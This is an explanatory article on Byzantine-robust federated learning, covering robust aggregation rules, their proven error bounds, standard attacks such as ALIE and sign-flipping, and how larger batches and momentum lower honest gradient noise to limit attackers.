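# Variance reduction as a defence against Byzantine clients in federated learning

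## What is Byzantine-robust federated learning, and where does honest gradient noise come from?

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. These parties, called clients, may be hospitals, banks or mobile phones. Each client computes model updates from its own data and sends only those updates to a central server, which merges them. This suits medicine and finance, where law or ethics often forbids moving raw records between institutions. It also spreads the computation over many machines.

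The server has little control over what clients send, since a client may run faulty hardware, hold corrupted records or belong to someone who wants the training to fail. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing defences, calls all such clients "Byzantine". The word goes back to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some send false messages. A Byzantine client may send any vector, while an honest client follows the protocol. Byzantine-robust federated learning is the study of training procedures that still produce a good model when some of the clients, fewer than half, are Byzantine.

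Most defences replace the server's averaging step with a rule that resists outliers. But honest messages also differ from one another, partly because each client computes its update from a few randomly chosen samples. In *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019) asked whether malicious messages become easier to distinguish when honest clients send less noisy ones. Techniques that lower this noise are called variance reduction, and their value as a defence depends on how much of the variation among honest messages they can remove.

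### The training loop

Let n be the number of clients, G the number that are honest and δ the fraction that are Byzantine, so that G = (1 − δ)n. The model is a list x of numbers, often millions of them. Training runs in rounds of four steps each.

1. The server broadcasts the current model x to all clients.
2. Each honest client computes a gradient at x from its own data and returns it. The gradient is a vector with one entry per model parameter, and it points in the direction in which the client's loss (its measure of prediction error) rises fastest.
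3. Each Byzantine client returns an arbitrary vector.
4. The server combines the n vectors into one with an aggregation rule F and moves the model a short distance against the result.

With γ for the step size and v₁, …, vₙ for the vectors that arrive in round t, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\, F(v_1,\dots,v_n).$$

Many deployed systems use a variant called federated averaging, in which each client takes several local training steps before reporting back. The theory of Byzantine robustness mostly covers the simpler loop above, in which each client sends one gradient per round.

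The server wants a model that works well for the honest clients. If each of them holds m samples, and f_{i,j}(x) is the loss of model x on sample j of client i, the objective is

$$\min_x\ f(x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} f_i(x),\qquad f_i(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_{i,j}(x).$$

Byzantine clients do not appear in it, since nobody can say what data they hold, or whether they hold any.

In ordinary distributed training F is the plain mean, and a single Byzantine client can defeat it. In the simplest attack, given by Wu and colleagues, the attacker sends minus the sum of everyone else's vectors, so the mean is zero and the model never moves. If three honest clients send 3, 4 and 5, for example, the attacker sends −12. The attacker can also force the mean to any target u by sending n·u minus the sum of the others. In the same example, sending −28 produces a mean of −4, the negative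 of the honest average, so the update increases the loss instead of reducing it.

This attack requires knowledge of the other clients' messages. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) states the usual assumption that Byzantine clients see every vector the others transmit, know the server's aggregation rule and can coordinate. This is pessimistic for most real deployments, but a defence that works under it does not rely on attackers lacking information. Theorists do usually assume that the same clients are Byzantine throughout the run, and they require these clients to make up less than half of the total. Without an honest majority the problem has no solution, because a Byzantine majority could run the honest protocol on invented data, and the server could not tell that the minority was the honest group.

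### Two sources of disagreement among honest clients

Computing the full gradient ∇f_i in every round takes a lot of computation because it uses all m local samples. A client therefore usually draws a small random batch of b samples, sometimes only one, and averages their gradients. This average, called a stochastic gradient, equals the full gradient in expectation, but in any one round it differs from it by a random amount.

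Honest vectors thus differ for two reasons. One is the luck of the draw within each client, which sampling noise σ² measures. The other is that clients hold different data, so that even their full gradients differ, and heterogeneity ζ² measures that. Writing g_i for client i's stochastic gradient, the standard assumptions are that at every model x

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\|^2\le\sigma^2,\qquad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\le\zeta^2.$$

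Wu and colleagues use the names inner variation and outer variation for the two quantities.

In a small example, three honest clients hold two samples each and the model has a single parameter, so gradients are plain numbers. The sample gradients are 1 and 3 at the first client, 3 and 5 at the second, and 5 and 7 at the third. Their full gradients are 2, 4 and 6. A client that draws one sample at random gets a gradient exactly 1 away from its full gradient, so σ² = 1. The full gradients lie 2, 0 and 2 away from their average of 4, so ζ² = (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. If every client instead holds a copy of all six samples, all full gradients become 4 and ζ² drops to zero, but a single draw can now range from 1 to 7, and σ² rises to about 3.67. The sum of σ² and ζ² is about 3.67 in both cases, and the way the data is distributed among clients determines how much of it falls under each.

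Of the two parts, a client can reduce only the sampling noise, either by spending more computation or by reusing old gradients. Heterogeneity stays even when every client computes its full gradient exactly, and it limits what any defence can achieve (a later section gives the bounds). Some heterogeneity remains even when all clients draw their data from the same population. Wu and colleagues point out that ζ² is then proportional to 1/m, so it is small for clients with large datasets and appreciable for those with a few dozen records.

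Both assumptions require one constant that holds at every x. Even two clients whose losses are parabolas of different steepness violate the second assumption, because the gap between their gradients grows without limit as x moves away from the minimum.

### Robust aggregators

A robust aggregator replaces the mean in step 4, and its output should stay near the honest mean whatever the Byzantine clients send. Five rules are common in the literature. To compare them, suppose four honest clients send 3, 4, 4 and 5 and one Byzantine client sends 1000. The honest mean is 4, and the plain mean of all five is 203.2.

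The coordinate-wise median treats each entry of the vectors separately and takes the middle value. Here it returns 4.

The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. It discards the δn largest and the δn smallest values and averages the rest, which gives about 4.33. The server needs δ, or an upper bound on it, to determine how many values to discard.

The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the vectors received:

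$$\arg\min_{y}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|y-v_i\|.$$

The geometric median minimizes the sum of unsquared distances to the clients' vectors, so a vector a thousand units away pulls on the result no harder than one nearby. It has no closed formula in more than one dimension, so servers approximate it by iteration. With one parameter, it equals the ordinary median and returns 4.

Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − δn − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the vector with the lowest score. The output is always a message that some client sent, in this example one of the 4s. Krum, too, needs the number of Byzantine clients in advance.

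*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proposes centered clipping. The server subtracts a reference point, normally the previous round's aggregate, from each vector. It shortens every difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, averages the differences and adds the average to the reference. With reference 4 and τ = 2, the outlier contributes a difference of 2 instead of 996, and the rule returns 4.4. The computation grows linearly with n, whereas Krum compares every pair of vectors. However, τ needs to match the spread of honest vectors, which the server does not observe directly.

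### Measuring robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the definition that recent work mostly uses. An aggregator F is κ-robust if, for any n vectors and any subset S of G of them with average v̄_S,

$$\|F(v_1,\dots,v_n)-\bar v_S\|^2\ \le\ \frac{\kappa}{G}\sum_{i\in S}\|v_i-\bar v_S\|^2.$$

The left-hand side is the squared error, and the right-hand side is κ times the spread of the vectors in S. The inequality must hold for every S of the right size because the server does not know which subset is honest. If all honest vectors are equal, the right-hand side is zero and F must return their common value. If they are independent stochastic gradients, the right-hand side is on average at most κ(σ² + ζ²), so more gradient noise loosens the bound on the error an attacker can cause.

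Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can bring κ to zero while δ is positive. To illustrate the proof, suppose eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 1. If the eight zeros are the honest messages, they have no spread, so F must return 0. But the honest messages could instead be the two ones and six of the zeros. F would still return 0, while the honest average would be 0.25. The squared error would then be 0.0625 and the spread 0.1875, so κ must be at least one third. In general, κ ≥ δ/(1 − 2δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches one half.

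They also worked out coefficients for four of the five rules, using a version of Krum that counts G nearest neighbours. The table gives the formula for each coefficient in terms of δ, along with two values computed from it.

| Rule | Proven κ | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6δ(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.84 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 − δ)²/(1 − 2δ)² | 5.06 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 − δ)²/(1 − 2δ)² | 5.06 | 36 |
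| Krum | 6(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) | 6.75 | 18 |
| Lower limit for any rule | δ/(1 − 2δ) | 0.125 | 2 |

Only the trimmed mean has a coefficient that shrinks to zero as δ does. The other three have some error even when no client attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues show why with an example in which an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum can only return +1 or −1, however many clients take part.

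Centered clipping has a related guarantee. Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule (δ,c)-robust if its expected squared error is at most cδρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors. The product cδ corresponds to κ, up to a factor of two. They prove that centered clipping satisfies this definition with c = 4000 when at most a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, and say they did not try to optimise the constant.

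These coefficients are worst-case guarantees and poorly predict which rule will do best in a given experiment. In a 2023 test by Allouah and colleagues on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 4 of 17 clients were Byzantine and the honest clients held very different data. The trimmed mean has the smaller proven κ at that δ, but its accuracy under the worst of five attacks was 27%, compared with 58% for the geometric median.

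The same experiment also included nearest neighbour mixing, a step before aggregation that replaces every vector with the average of the G vectors closest to it, itself included. This pulls the honest vectors together. The worst-case accuracies rose to 79% for the trimmed mean and 75% for the geometric median. In theory, mixing turns a coefficient κ into at most 8δ(κ + 1)/(1 − δ), which has the best possible dependence on δ when δ is small, but the constants are loose. For the geometric median, the new bound improves on the old one only when fewer than about 9% of clients are Byzantine, yet the experiment showed a clear gain at 24%. Mixing narrows the spread at the server, after the messages have arrived, whereas variance reduction in the sense of Wu and colleagues acts on each client's gradient before the client sends it.

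### What a convergence theorem can promise

The coefficient κ describes a single round. How errors of that size add up over thousands of rounds depends on the shape of the loss f, and theorems in this field assume one of a few shapes.

Smoothness is the mildest and nearly all of them require it. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

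A gradient then stays informative over a short step, and L determines how long the step may be.

A loss f is strongly convex if it curves upward everywhere at least as much as a quadratic with some fixed curvature μ > 0, meaning that f(x) ≥ f(y) + ⟨∇f(y), x − y⟩ + (μ/2)‖x − y‖² for all x and y. Such a loss has exactly one minimiser x*, so a theorem can bound the distance from the trained model to x*. Logistic regression with a quadratic penalty on the parameters, a common test problem, is strongly convex.

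The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition is weaker than strong convexity. It requires ½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*), where f* is the lowest value of the loss. This means the loss has a slope wherever it is above its minimum, and the least steepness allowed increases with the loss. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck above the minimum, though the surface may be wavy and have several minimisers. Every strongly convex loss satisfies the condition, as Li and colleagues note, but so do some non-convex losses, such as the standard example x² + 3 sin²x. Theorems for losses that satisfy the condition bound the excess loss f(x) − f*.

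Deep networks in general satisfy neither condition, and finding the global minimum of an arbitrary non-convex loss is computationally intractable. Theorems for this case therefore guarantee only a stationary point, a model at which the gradient is zero, or an approximate one with ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ε. This guarantee is much weaker, because a stationary point can be a good minimum, a bad one or a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Depending on the paper, convergence "to accuracy ε" can mean that the model is close to the best one or only that the gradient is small.

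### The standard attacks

Theorems cover every possible attack, whereas experiments have to choose some. The same handful appears in most papers.

| Attack | What each Byzantine client sends |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | A random vector, typically drawn around the honest mean with a large variance |
| Sign-flipping | A gradient with its sign reversed, often enlarged |
| Label-flipping | A correctly computed gradient on samples with wrong labels |
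| "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) | The honest mean, shifted in every coordinate by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation |
| Inner-product manipulation (IPM) | The honest mean times a negative number, usually a small one |

Attack settings vary between papers. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a variance of 30 for the Gaussian attack and −3 times the honest mean for sign-flipping. Inner-product manipulation has a similar formula to sign-flipping and differs mainly in purpose and scale. The attacker tries to make the aggregate's inner product with the true gradient negative, because a step against such an aggregate raises the loss. A small negative multiple of the honest mean is often enough to do this, and it looks harmless.

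The shift size in ALIE and the multiple in IPM are free parameters, and a badly chosen value makes a defence look stronger than it is. The library of González and colleagues therefore includes versions that try a range of values in each round and keep the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest mean. Gaussian and sign-flipped vectors tend to be large enough for a robust aggregator to limit. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, ALIE and IPM instead hide small perturbations inside the variance of the honest gradients, so how much they can hide depends on how noisy those gradients are.

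## Why does honest noise help an attacker?

Sampling noise makes honest clients send different vectors, so the server has to accept some variation as normal. An attacker can then send a vector that looks normal but differs from the true gradient in a harmful direction. If every honest client sent the same vector, the server could adopt whichever vector more than half of the clients sent, because honest clients are the majority, and Byzantine messages would have no effect.

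Suppose a model has a single parameter, 20 of 70 clients are Byzantine, and the server uses the median. The 50 honest gradients follow a normal distribution around the true gradient with standard deviation σ. If all 20 attackers send high numbers, the median of the 70 falls near the 35th smallest honest gradient. This is the 70th percentile of the honest distribution, about 0.52σ above the true gradient. A number just above that percentile shifts the median as much as a far larger one would. About 15 honest clients also send numbers above it, so the attackers do not stand out. Halving σ halves the shift.

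### The geometric-median lemma

Wu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the geometric median, in any number of dimensions and against any attack. With z for the geometric median of all n vectors and δ below one half,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-\nabla f(x)\|^2\ \le\ C^2(\sigma^2+\zeta^2),\qquad C=\frac{2-2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

C² equals the coefficient κ for this rule in the earlier table. The lemma measures the error from the true gradient, whereas κ-robustness measures it from the average of the honest vectors in that round.

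The proof needs little more than the triangle inequality. Shift the coordinates so that the true gradient sits at the origin, which makes ‖z‖ the error. Every honest vector satisfies ‖z − vᵢ‖ ≥ ‖z‖ − ‖vᵢ‖, and every Byzantine vector satisfies ‖z − vᵢ‖ ≥ ‖vᵢ‖ − ‖z‖. Adding up all n inequalities gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z-v_i\|\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v_i\|+(1-2\delta)\,n\,\|z\|-2\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|v_i\|.$$

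By definition z has the smallest total distance to the vectors, so the left-hand side is at most the total distance from the origin, which is the first sum on the right. Cancelling that sum leaves

$$\|z\|\ \le\ \frac{2}{(1-2\delta)\,n}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|v_i\|\ =\ C\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|v_i\|.$$

The Byzantine vectors no longer appear, regardless of their length. Squaring both sides and taking expectations finishes the proof, because the mean squared length of the honest vectors is the sum of the sampling noise, at most σ², and the spread of the full gradients, at most ζ².

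With 20 Byzantine clients among 70, δ is 2/7, C is 10/3 and C² is about 11.1. If all honest clients hold the same data, so that ζ = 0, the bound depends only on the sampling noise.

| Sampling noise σ² | Bound on the squared error | Same bound as a distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.0111 | 0.105 |

The three noise levels are realistic for at least one problem. In a logistic regression test with 50 honest and 20 Byzantine clients, Wu and colleagues measured variances of the same orders of magnitude among the honest messages. The largest came from clients that drew single samples, the middle from batches of 50, and the smallest from SAGA, a variance-reduction method explained in a later section.

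These figures are all upper bounds on the error of the aggregate, not probabilities of detecting an attacker. The geometric median does not classify clients as honest or malicious, although Wu and colleagues motivate their method by saying that malicious messages become easier to identify. A Byzantine vector in the middle of the honest cluster goes unnoticed at every noise level. Lower noise shrinks the cluster, which reduces the harm an unnoticed vector can do.

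The limits are also loose in benign cases. In the one-parameter example above, the squared error is 0.52² σ², or about 0.27σ², which is roughly a fortieth of what the lemma allows. The lemma is useful because its limit is proportional to the variance.

No rule can avoid that proportionality within a single round, because the server cannot distinguish a few unusual values sent by honest clients from values sent by attackers. This is also why κ stayed above zero. Karimireddy and colleagues apply this argument to random gradients with rare spikes of size ρ/√δ and obtain an unavoidable squared error of order δρ². As before, ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, which is 2σ² when clients hold the same data.

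### Noise near the optimum

Whether an error of a given size does any damage depends on the length of the true gradient. For an L-smooth loss and a step size γ of at most 1/L, one update with aggregate F satisfies

$$f(x_t)-f(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2-\|F-\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\Big).$$

The loss is certain to fall only while the gradient is longer than the error. This is usually true early in training. As the model approaches a minimum, however, the full gradient tends to zero while σ stays the same, because the gradients of individual samples still differ even when their average is zero. For example, a client holding two samples with gradients +1 and −1 has a full gradient of 0, but it sends +1 or −1 when it draws one of them at random.

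Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues argue in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the training loop with randomly sampled gradients) is vulnerable because the variance of its gradient estimates does not go to zero. Byzantine clients can hide their updates in this noise and create a large bias even when the aggregator is robust. With the geometric median, progress is guaranteed on average only while the gradient is longer than Cσ, the last column of the table above. This threshold is 1.05 at σ² = 0.1, while at σ² = 0.001 the model can keep improving until the gradient is ten times shorter.

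The first analysis of Krum turned the comparison between noise and gradient into an explicit condition. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, ask of an aggregator that its expected output have a positive inner product with the true gradient, along with a technical condition on its higher moments. Let B = δn be the number of Byzantine clients, with 2B + 2 < n, and let the honest gradients be independent draws from one distribution. Krum then meets the requirement if

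$$K\sigma<\|\nabla f(x)\|,\qquad K^2=2\left(n-B+\frac{B(n-B-2)+B^2(n-B-1)}{n-2B-2}\right).$$

The variance-to-norm condition requires the true gradient to be longer than a radius Kσ. Krum may select a Byzantine vector, but only if its score is as low as that of every honest vector. This limits how far the selected vector can be from the honest ones, and the limit depends on their own spread. The proof uses this limit to show that Krum's expected output lies within Kσ of the true gradient. When the condition holds, the expected output therefore still points uphill, and a step in the opposite direction reduces the loss.

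The condition is very hard to meet. For 20 Byzantine clients among 70, K is about 39.6, so the gradient must be longer than 12.5 at σ² = 0.1 and longer than 1.25 at σ² = 0.001. The convergence theorem assumes that a slightly stronger form of the condition holds at every model. Near a minimum, this is possible only if the noise vanishes along with the gradient. Blanchard and colleagues take the theorem to mean that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat". In this region, the gradient's length is at most Kσ and attackers can use the noise to bias the server's choice. They suggest larger batches as a partial remedy.

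Later work applied the condition to other aggregation rules. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) lists a version with its own constant for each rule in its experiments. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault call the need for a low variance-to-norm ratio the main weakness of the defences then in use. Two then-recent attacks had often kept models from fitting even their own training data.

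Much of the factor of 40 came from the proof technique. When the Byzantine share δ is fixed, K grows in proportion to n, reaching about 368 for 200 Byzantine clients among 700. Blanchard and colleagues did not determine whether a smaller factor would suffice. For a slightly modified Krum, Allouah and colleagues later proved a coefficient that depends only on δ. At δ = 2/7 it equals 10, so the expected output is within √10 σ, or about 3.2σ, of the true gradient for any number of clients.

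*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) improves the bounds for Krum again and gives the first guarantee for MultiKrum, an extension that practitioners often prefer because it performs better in experiments. Sharper constants shrink the flat region, but its size is still proportional to σ.

The same comparison appears in current work on other optimisers. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) analyses a method that orthogonalises the aggregated momentum before each step, which controls the step's length. Its descent inequality guarantees that a step lowers the loss only if the norm of the gradient exceeds twice the error of the aggregated momentum plus a small term for the step length. The trade-off is the same even though the norm is not the Euclidean one used here.

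### How a small bias accumulates

An error of 0.52σ may be tolerable in a single round, but training runs for thousands of rounds, and the attackers can push in the same direction in all of them. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as coupling the attack across time, and attribute the success of ALIE and inner-product manipulation to it.

Honest noise takes a new random direction in every round, so it largely cancels over time, whereas a constant bias adds up. In the earlier example, the average of the 50 honest gradients has a standard deviation of σ/√50, or 0.14σ. Over 100 rounds with step size γ, this noise moves the model by about 1.4γσ. A constant bias of 0.52σ moves it by 52γσ over the same period if nothing opposes it.

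On a strongly convex loss, the true gradient opposes the drift, growing at least at the rate μ as the model moves away from the minimiser x*. On a parabola of curvature μ, the drift stops where the gradient cancels the bias, so a bias of length e holds the model at a distance e/μ from x*. This distance is larger when the loss is flatter, and it does not depend on the step size. In attack-free training, a smaller step averages the noise over more rounds and brings the model closer to x*, but here it only makes the model approach the same wrong point more slowly.

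Wu and colleagues turn the geometric-median lemma into a guarantee of the same form. For a strongly convex loss and a constant step size below μ/(2L²), SGD with an exact geometric median approaches x* at a geometric rate until the mean squared distance is at most

$$\frac{4C^2(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)}{\mu^2}.$$

Sampling noise and heterogeneity have equal weight in this error floor. With 20 of 70 clients Byzantine and identical data, the floor is about 44σ²/μ². Like the lemma, it is a worst-case bound, and an actual run may end much closer to x*.

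The accumulation that makes the attack effective also makes it detectable. An honest client's deviation from the true gradient, averaged over 100 rounds, has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. A Byzantine client that sends the true gradient plus 0.52σ in every round has an average deviation of 0.52σ, about five standard deviations from zero, though it would not stand out in any single round. A defence can use this difference only if it combines each client's messages across rounds. Worker momentum, which the next section covers, does this.

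### A lower bound for methods that ignore who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that such a connection is necessary when the noise stays at its original level. They call a training method permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the gradients are shuffled among the clients, with a different shuffle in each round. Training with the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median or Krum is permutation-invariant when clients send plain stochastic gradients.

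The theorem makes these assumptions:

- All honest clients hold statistically identical data, so ζ = 0.
- Their stochastic gradients are independent and unbiased, with variance at most σ².
- The Byzantine clients see everything the honest clients compute, and the same clients are Byzantine throughout.
- The number of clients is large enough that δn ≥ 4(1 + log t), where t is the number of rounds.

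For any permutation-invariant method there is then a μ-strongly convex problem on which the expected excess loss after t rounds is at least of order

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

The condition on n is mild. With a Byzantine share of 2/7, about 143 clients are enough for 10,000 rounds, but 70 are enough for only 54 rounds.

The proof extends the single-round argument to a whole training run. Set p = δ/6 and take two problems with one parameter.

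1. In the first, every client is honest and the loss is (μ/2)x² − σ√p·x, with its minimum at σ√p/μ. A client's stochastic gradient is μx most of the time, but with probability p it is μx − σ/√p. These rare spikes carry all the noise, and they are also the only sign that the minimum is not at zero.
2. In the second, the loss is (μ/2)x², with its minimum at zero, and honest clients always send μx without any noise. The Byzantine clients draw a random number of spikes in each round, with the same distribution as in the first problem, and send that many.

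The expected number of spikes per round is δn/6, and the attackers have δn clients that can produce them. With probability at least one half, this is enough in all t rounds. The server then receives the same gradients in both problems, apart from their order, so a permutation-invariant method must return the same model for both. Since the two minima lie σ√p/μ apart, that model is wrong for at least one of the problems. Multiplying the squared gap by μ gives δσ²/(6μ), and the guaranteed error is a constant fraction of this.

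In the first problem, the spikes come from different clients in each round, while in the second only the fixed Byzantine group ever sends them. Shuffling destroys the information that separates the two. If the attackers could take over different clients in each round, this information would not exist, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound would then hold for every algorithm. The same concern applies to clients that impersonate others, and the paper suggests registering all participants in advance.

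Memory alone does not exempt a method from the theorem. If a server keeps a running average of its past aggregates, shuffling the clients would not change that average, so the method is still permutation-invariant. The same is true of centered clipping, which uses the previous aggregate as its reference point. In a 2021 experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, ALIE significantly reduced accuracy for every robust aggregator tested, including centered clipping, when clients sent plain gradients.

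For strongly convex problems with identical data, the lower bound on excess loss is of order δσ²/μ. On a parabola of curvature μ, this corresponds to a squared distance of order δσ²/μ², whereas the geometric-median theorem of Wu and colleagues guarantees 4C²σ²/μ². Both are proportional to σ². As the attackers disappear, the lower bound goes to zero with δ, but C falls only to 2, which leaves the theorem with a floor of 16σ²/μ² even when there are no attackers.

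### When the noise alone defeats the median

Part of the residual error at δ = 0 is real, because the median and Krum are designed to find a typical vector, which need not be near the mean. The earlier example of honest clients that send +1 or −1 with equal probability shows this. Karimireddy and colleagues give two more examples with no attacker.

One example uses skewed noise with a single peak. The density is 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, so most values lie just above 1 and a few are much larger. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, but its median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. As the number of clients grows, the sample median converges to this value, which remains about 0.24 below the mean. Rare large gradients contribute to the true mean, but a median-type rule discounts them as it would an attack.

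Dividing the squared gap by the variance makes the distributions comparable. The table gives the squared error of the median with one parameter, no attacker and a very large number of clients (an odd number in the last row).

| Shape of the honest noise | Squared error of the median |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0 |
| Skewed, density 3/x⁴ | 0.08σ² |
| Two equal peaks at +1 and −1 | σ² |

All three are within the geometric-median lemma's bound of 4σ² at δ = 0. The same variance can therefore produce an error anywhere from zero to the variance itself.

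The other case is closer to practice. Karimireddy and colleagues made the MNIST digits unbalanced, so that each class was half as frequent as the one before it. They shuffled the data, divided it equally among 16 honest clients and let each client compute its gradient from a single sample. Gradients from the same class resemble one another much more than gradients from different classes, so the median-type rules gave results close to the cluster of gradients from the most frequent classes. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two largest classes, because the models had learned only those two digits. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited to this accuracy.

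Heterogeneity cannot explain the result, because shuffling had given all clients data from the same population. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that there are simple convex problems with bounded variance on which ordinary SGD converges, but SGD with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum misses the optimum for any number of clients, even when none of them is Byzantine.

The shape of the honest vectors' distribution also matters when attackers are present. Suppose that no honest vector is longer than ρ. The server can then shorten any longer vector to length ρ and take the mean. This leaves honest vectors unchanged, and a share δ of attackers can move the mean by at most about δρ, so the squared error is of order δ²ρ². The unavoidable error of order δρ² came from a distribution with rare, large spikes, which let an attacker pass off much larger vectors as honest ones.

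Based on these cases, Karimireddy and colleagues advise caution with the median and Krum when batches are small, which tends to give the noise several peaks, and when the noise has heavy tails, as is common with unbalanced data and in language tasks. They consider these rules adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, because the noise there is nearly normal.

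## How much noise do larger batches and momentum remove?

A client can make its gradient less noisy by averaging over more samples within a round, which takes more computation, or by averaging its own gradients from many rounds, which needs no extra gradients but mixes in out-of-date ones. In the formulas below, σ² is the noise of a gradient from a single sample.

### Larger batches

Suppose a client draws b samples independently. Each sample gradient misses the client's full gradient by an error with mean zero and mean square at most σ². When the client adds up b such errors, the products of different errors average to zero, so the mean square of the sum is at most bσ². Dividing the sum by b divides its mean square by b², which leaves

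$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac1b\sum_{k=1}^{b}\nabla f_{i,j_k}(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\Big\|^2\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{b}.$$

The variance is slightly lower if a client never draws the same sample twice within a batch. It is then multiplied by an extra factor of (m − b)/(m − 1), which reaches zero when the batch is the whole local dataset. For the client in the earlier example that holds all six samples, the variance falls from 3.67 for one sample to 1.83 for two independent draws, or to 1.47 for two different samples. When b is much smaller than m, ruling out repeats hardly changes the variance.

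Larger batches bring quickly diminishing returns. The bound on an aggregator's error, measured as a distance, is proportional to σ/√b, where b is the batch size, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times the computation per round. With 20 Byzantine clients among 70 and σ² = 0.1, the geometric median guarantees progress only while the gradient is longer than 1.05. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 100 lowers this threshold to 0.105.

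### The best batch size for a fixed budget

If the total amount of computation is fixed, larger batches also mean fewer updates. Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how to balance lower noise against fewer updates. If the honest clients together compute N sample gradients over T rounds, then N = TbG, so doubling b at fixed N halves T.

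Their analysis starts from a convergence theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues for clients that use worker momentum (explained below). It assumes that all clients draw from the same data distribution, that the loss is L-smooth and that the aggregator is (δ,c)-robust. Write Δ for the gap between the initial loss and its lowest value. The resulting upper bound on the squared gradient length, averaged over the run, has two terms that depend on b:

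$$16\,\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{3c\delta(1+c\delta n)(1-\delta)}{N}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt b}\;+\;\frac{32L\Delta\, n(1-\delta)}{N}\cdot b.$$

The first term falls as b grows, because the honest messages agree more closely. The second rises, because the server makes fewer updates. Setting the derivative to zero gives the batch size that minimises the bound:

$$b^*=\left(\frac{3\,c\delta\,(1+c\delta n)\,\sigma^4 N}{16\,L^2\Delta^2\,n^2(1-\delta)}\right)^{1/3}.$$

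The best batch size, b*, grows with the cube root of the computation budget, so eight times the budget doubles it. It also grows with the Byzantine share, δ. If cδn is large, raising δ from 1/8 to 3/8 with N unchanged multiplies b* by about 2.3.

As δ goes to zero, so does b*. Yang and colleagues warn against using tiny batches on this basis, because the huge number of rounds would require a lot of communication and leave GPUs partly idle. Still, without attackers, this bound gives no reason to prefer large batches, because many small noisy steps average out the noise about as well as a few accurate ones.

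Even with attackers, the theory predicts only a modest gain from tuning the batch size when the budget is large. One term of the bound, 16σ√(10LΔ(1 + cδn)(1 − δ)/N), does not depend on b. At b*, the two terms that do depend on b shrink as N^(−2/3), faster than the N^(−1/2) of this term, so they make up a smaller share of the bound as the budget grows. The 1/√b term comes from the start of the run, when a client's momentum consists of one batch and is as noisy as a plain gradient.

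The measured gain was much larger. Yang and colleagues trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with eight clients. Zero, one or three of the clients were Byzantine and used the ALIE attack. Every run made 160 passes over the data, whatever the batch size. The table gives test accuracy with the geometric median and the best of the eight initial step sizes they tried.

| Batch size per client | No attackers | 1 of 8 Byzantine | 3 of 8 Byzantine |
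|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.0% | 83.8% | 63.1% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 87.9% | 70.9% |
| 128 | 90.9% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| 256 | 89.3% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 512 | 88.2% | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| 1024 | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% |

The best batch size was 32 without attackers, 128 with one and 256 with three. Byzantine clients contribute no honest gradients, so N shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ in this experiment, and the formula predicts that the best batch size grows by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 between one and three attackers. The best size doubled for the geometric median and Krum, although the two largest sizes were nearly tied for Krum. For the coordinate-wise median and centered clipping, it quadrupled.

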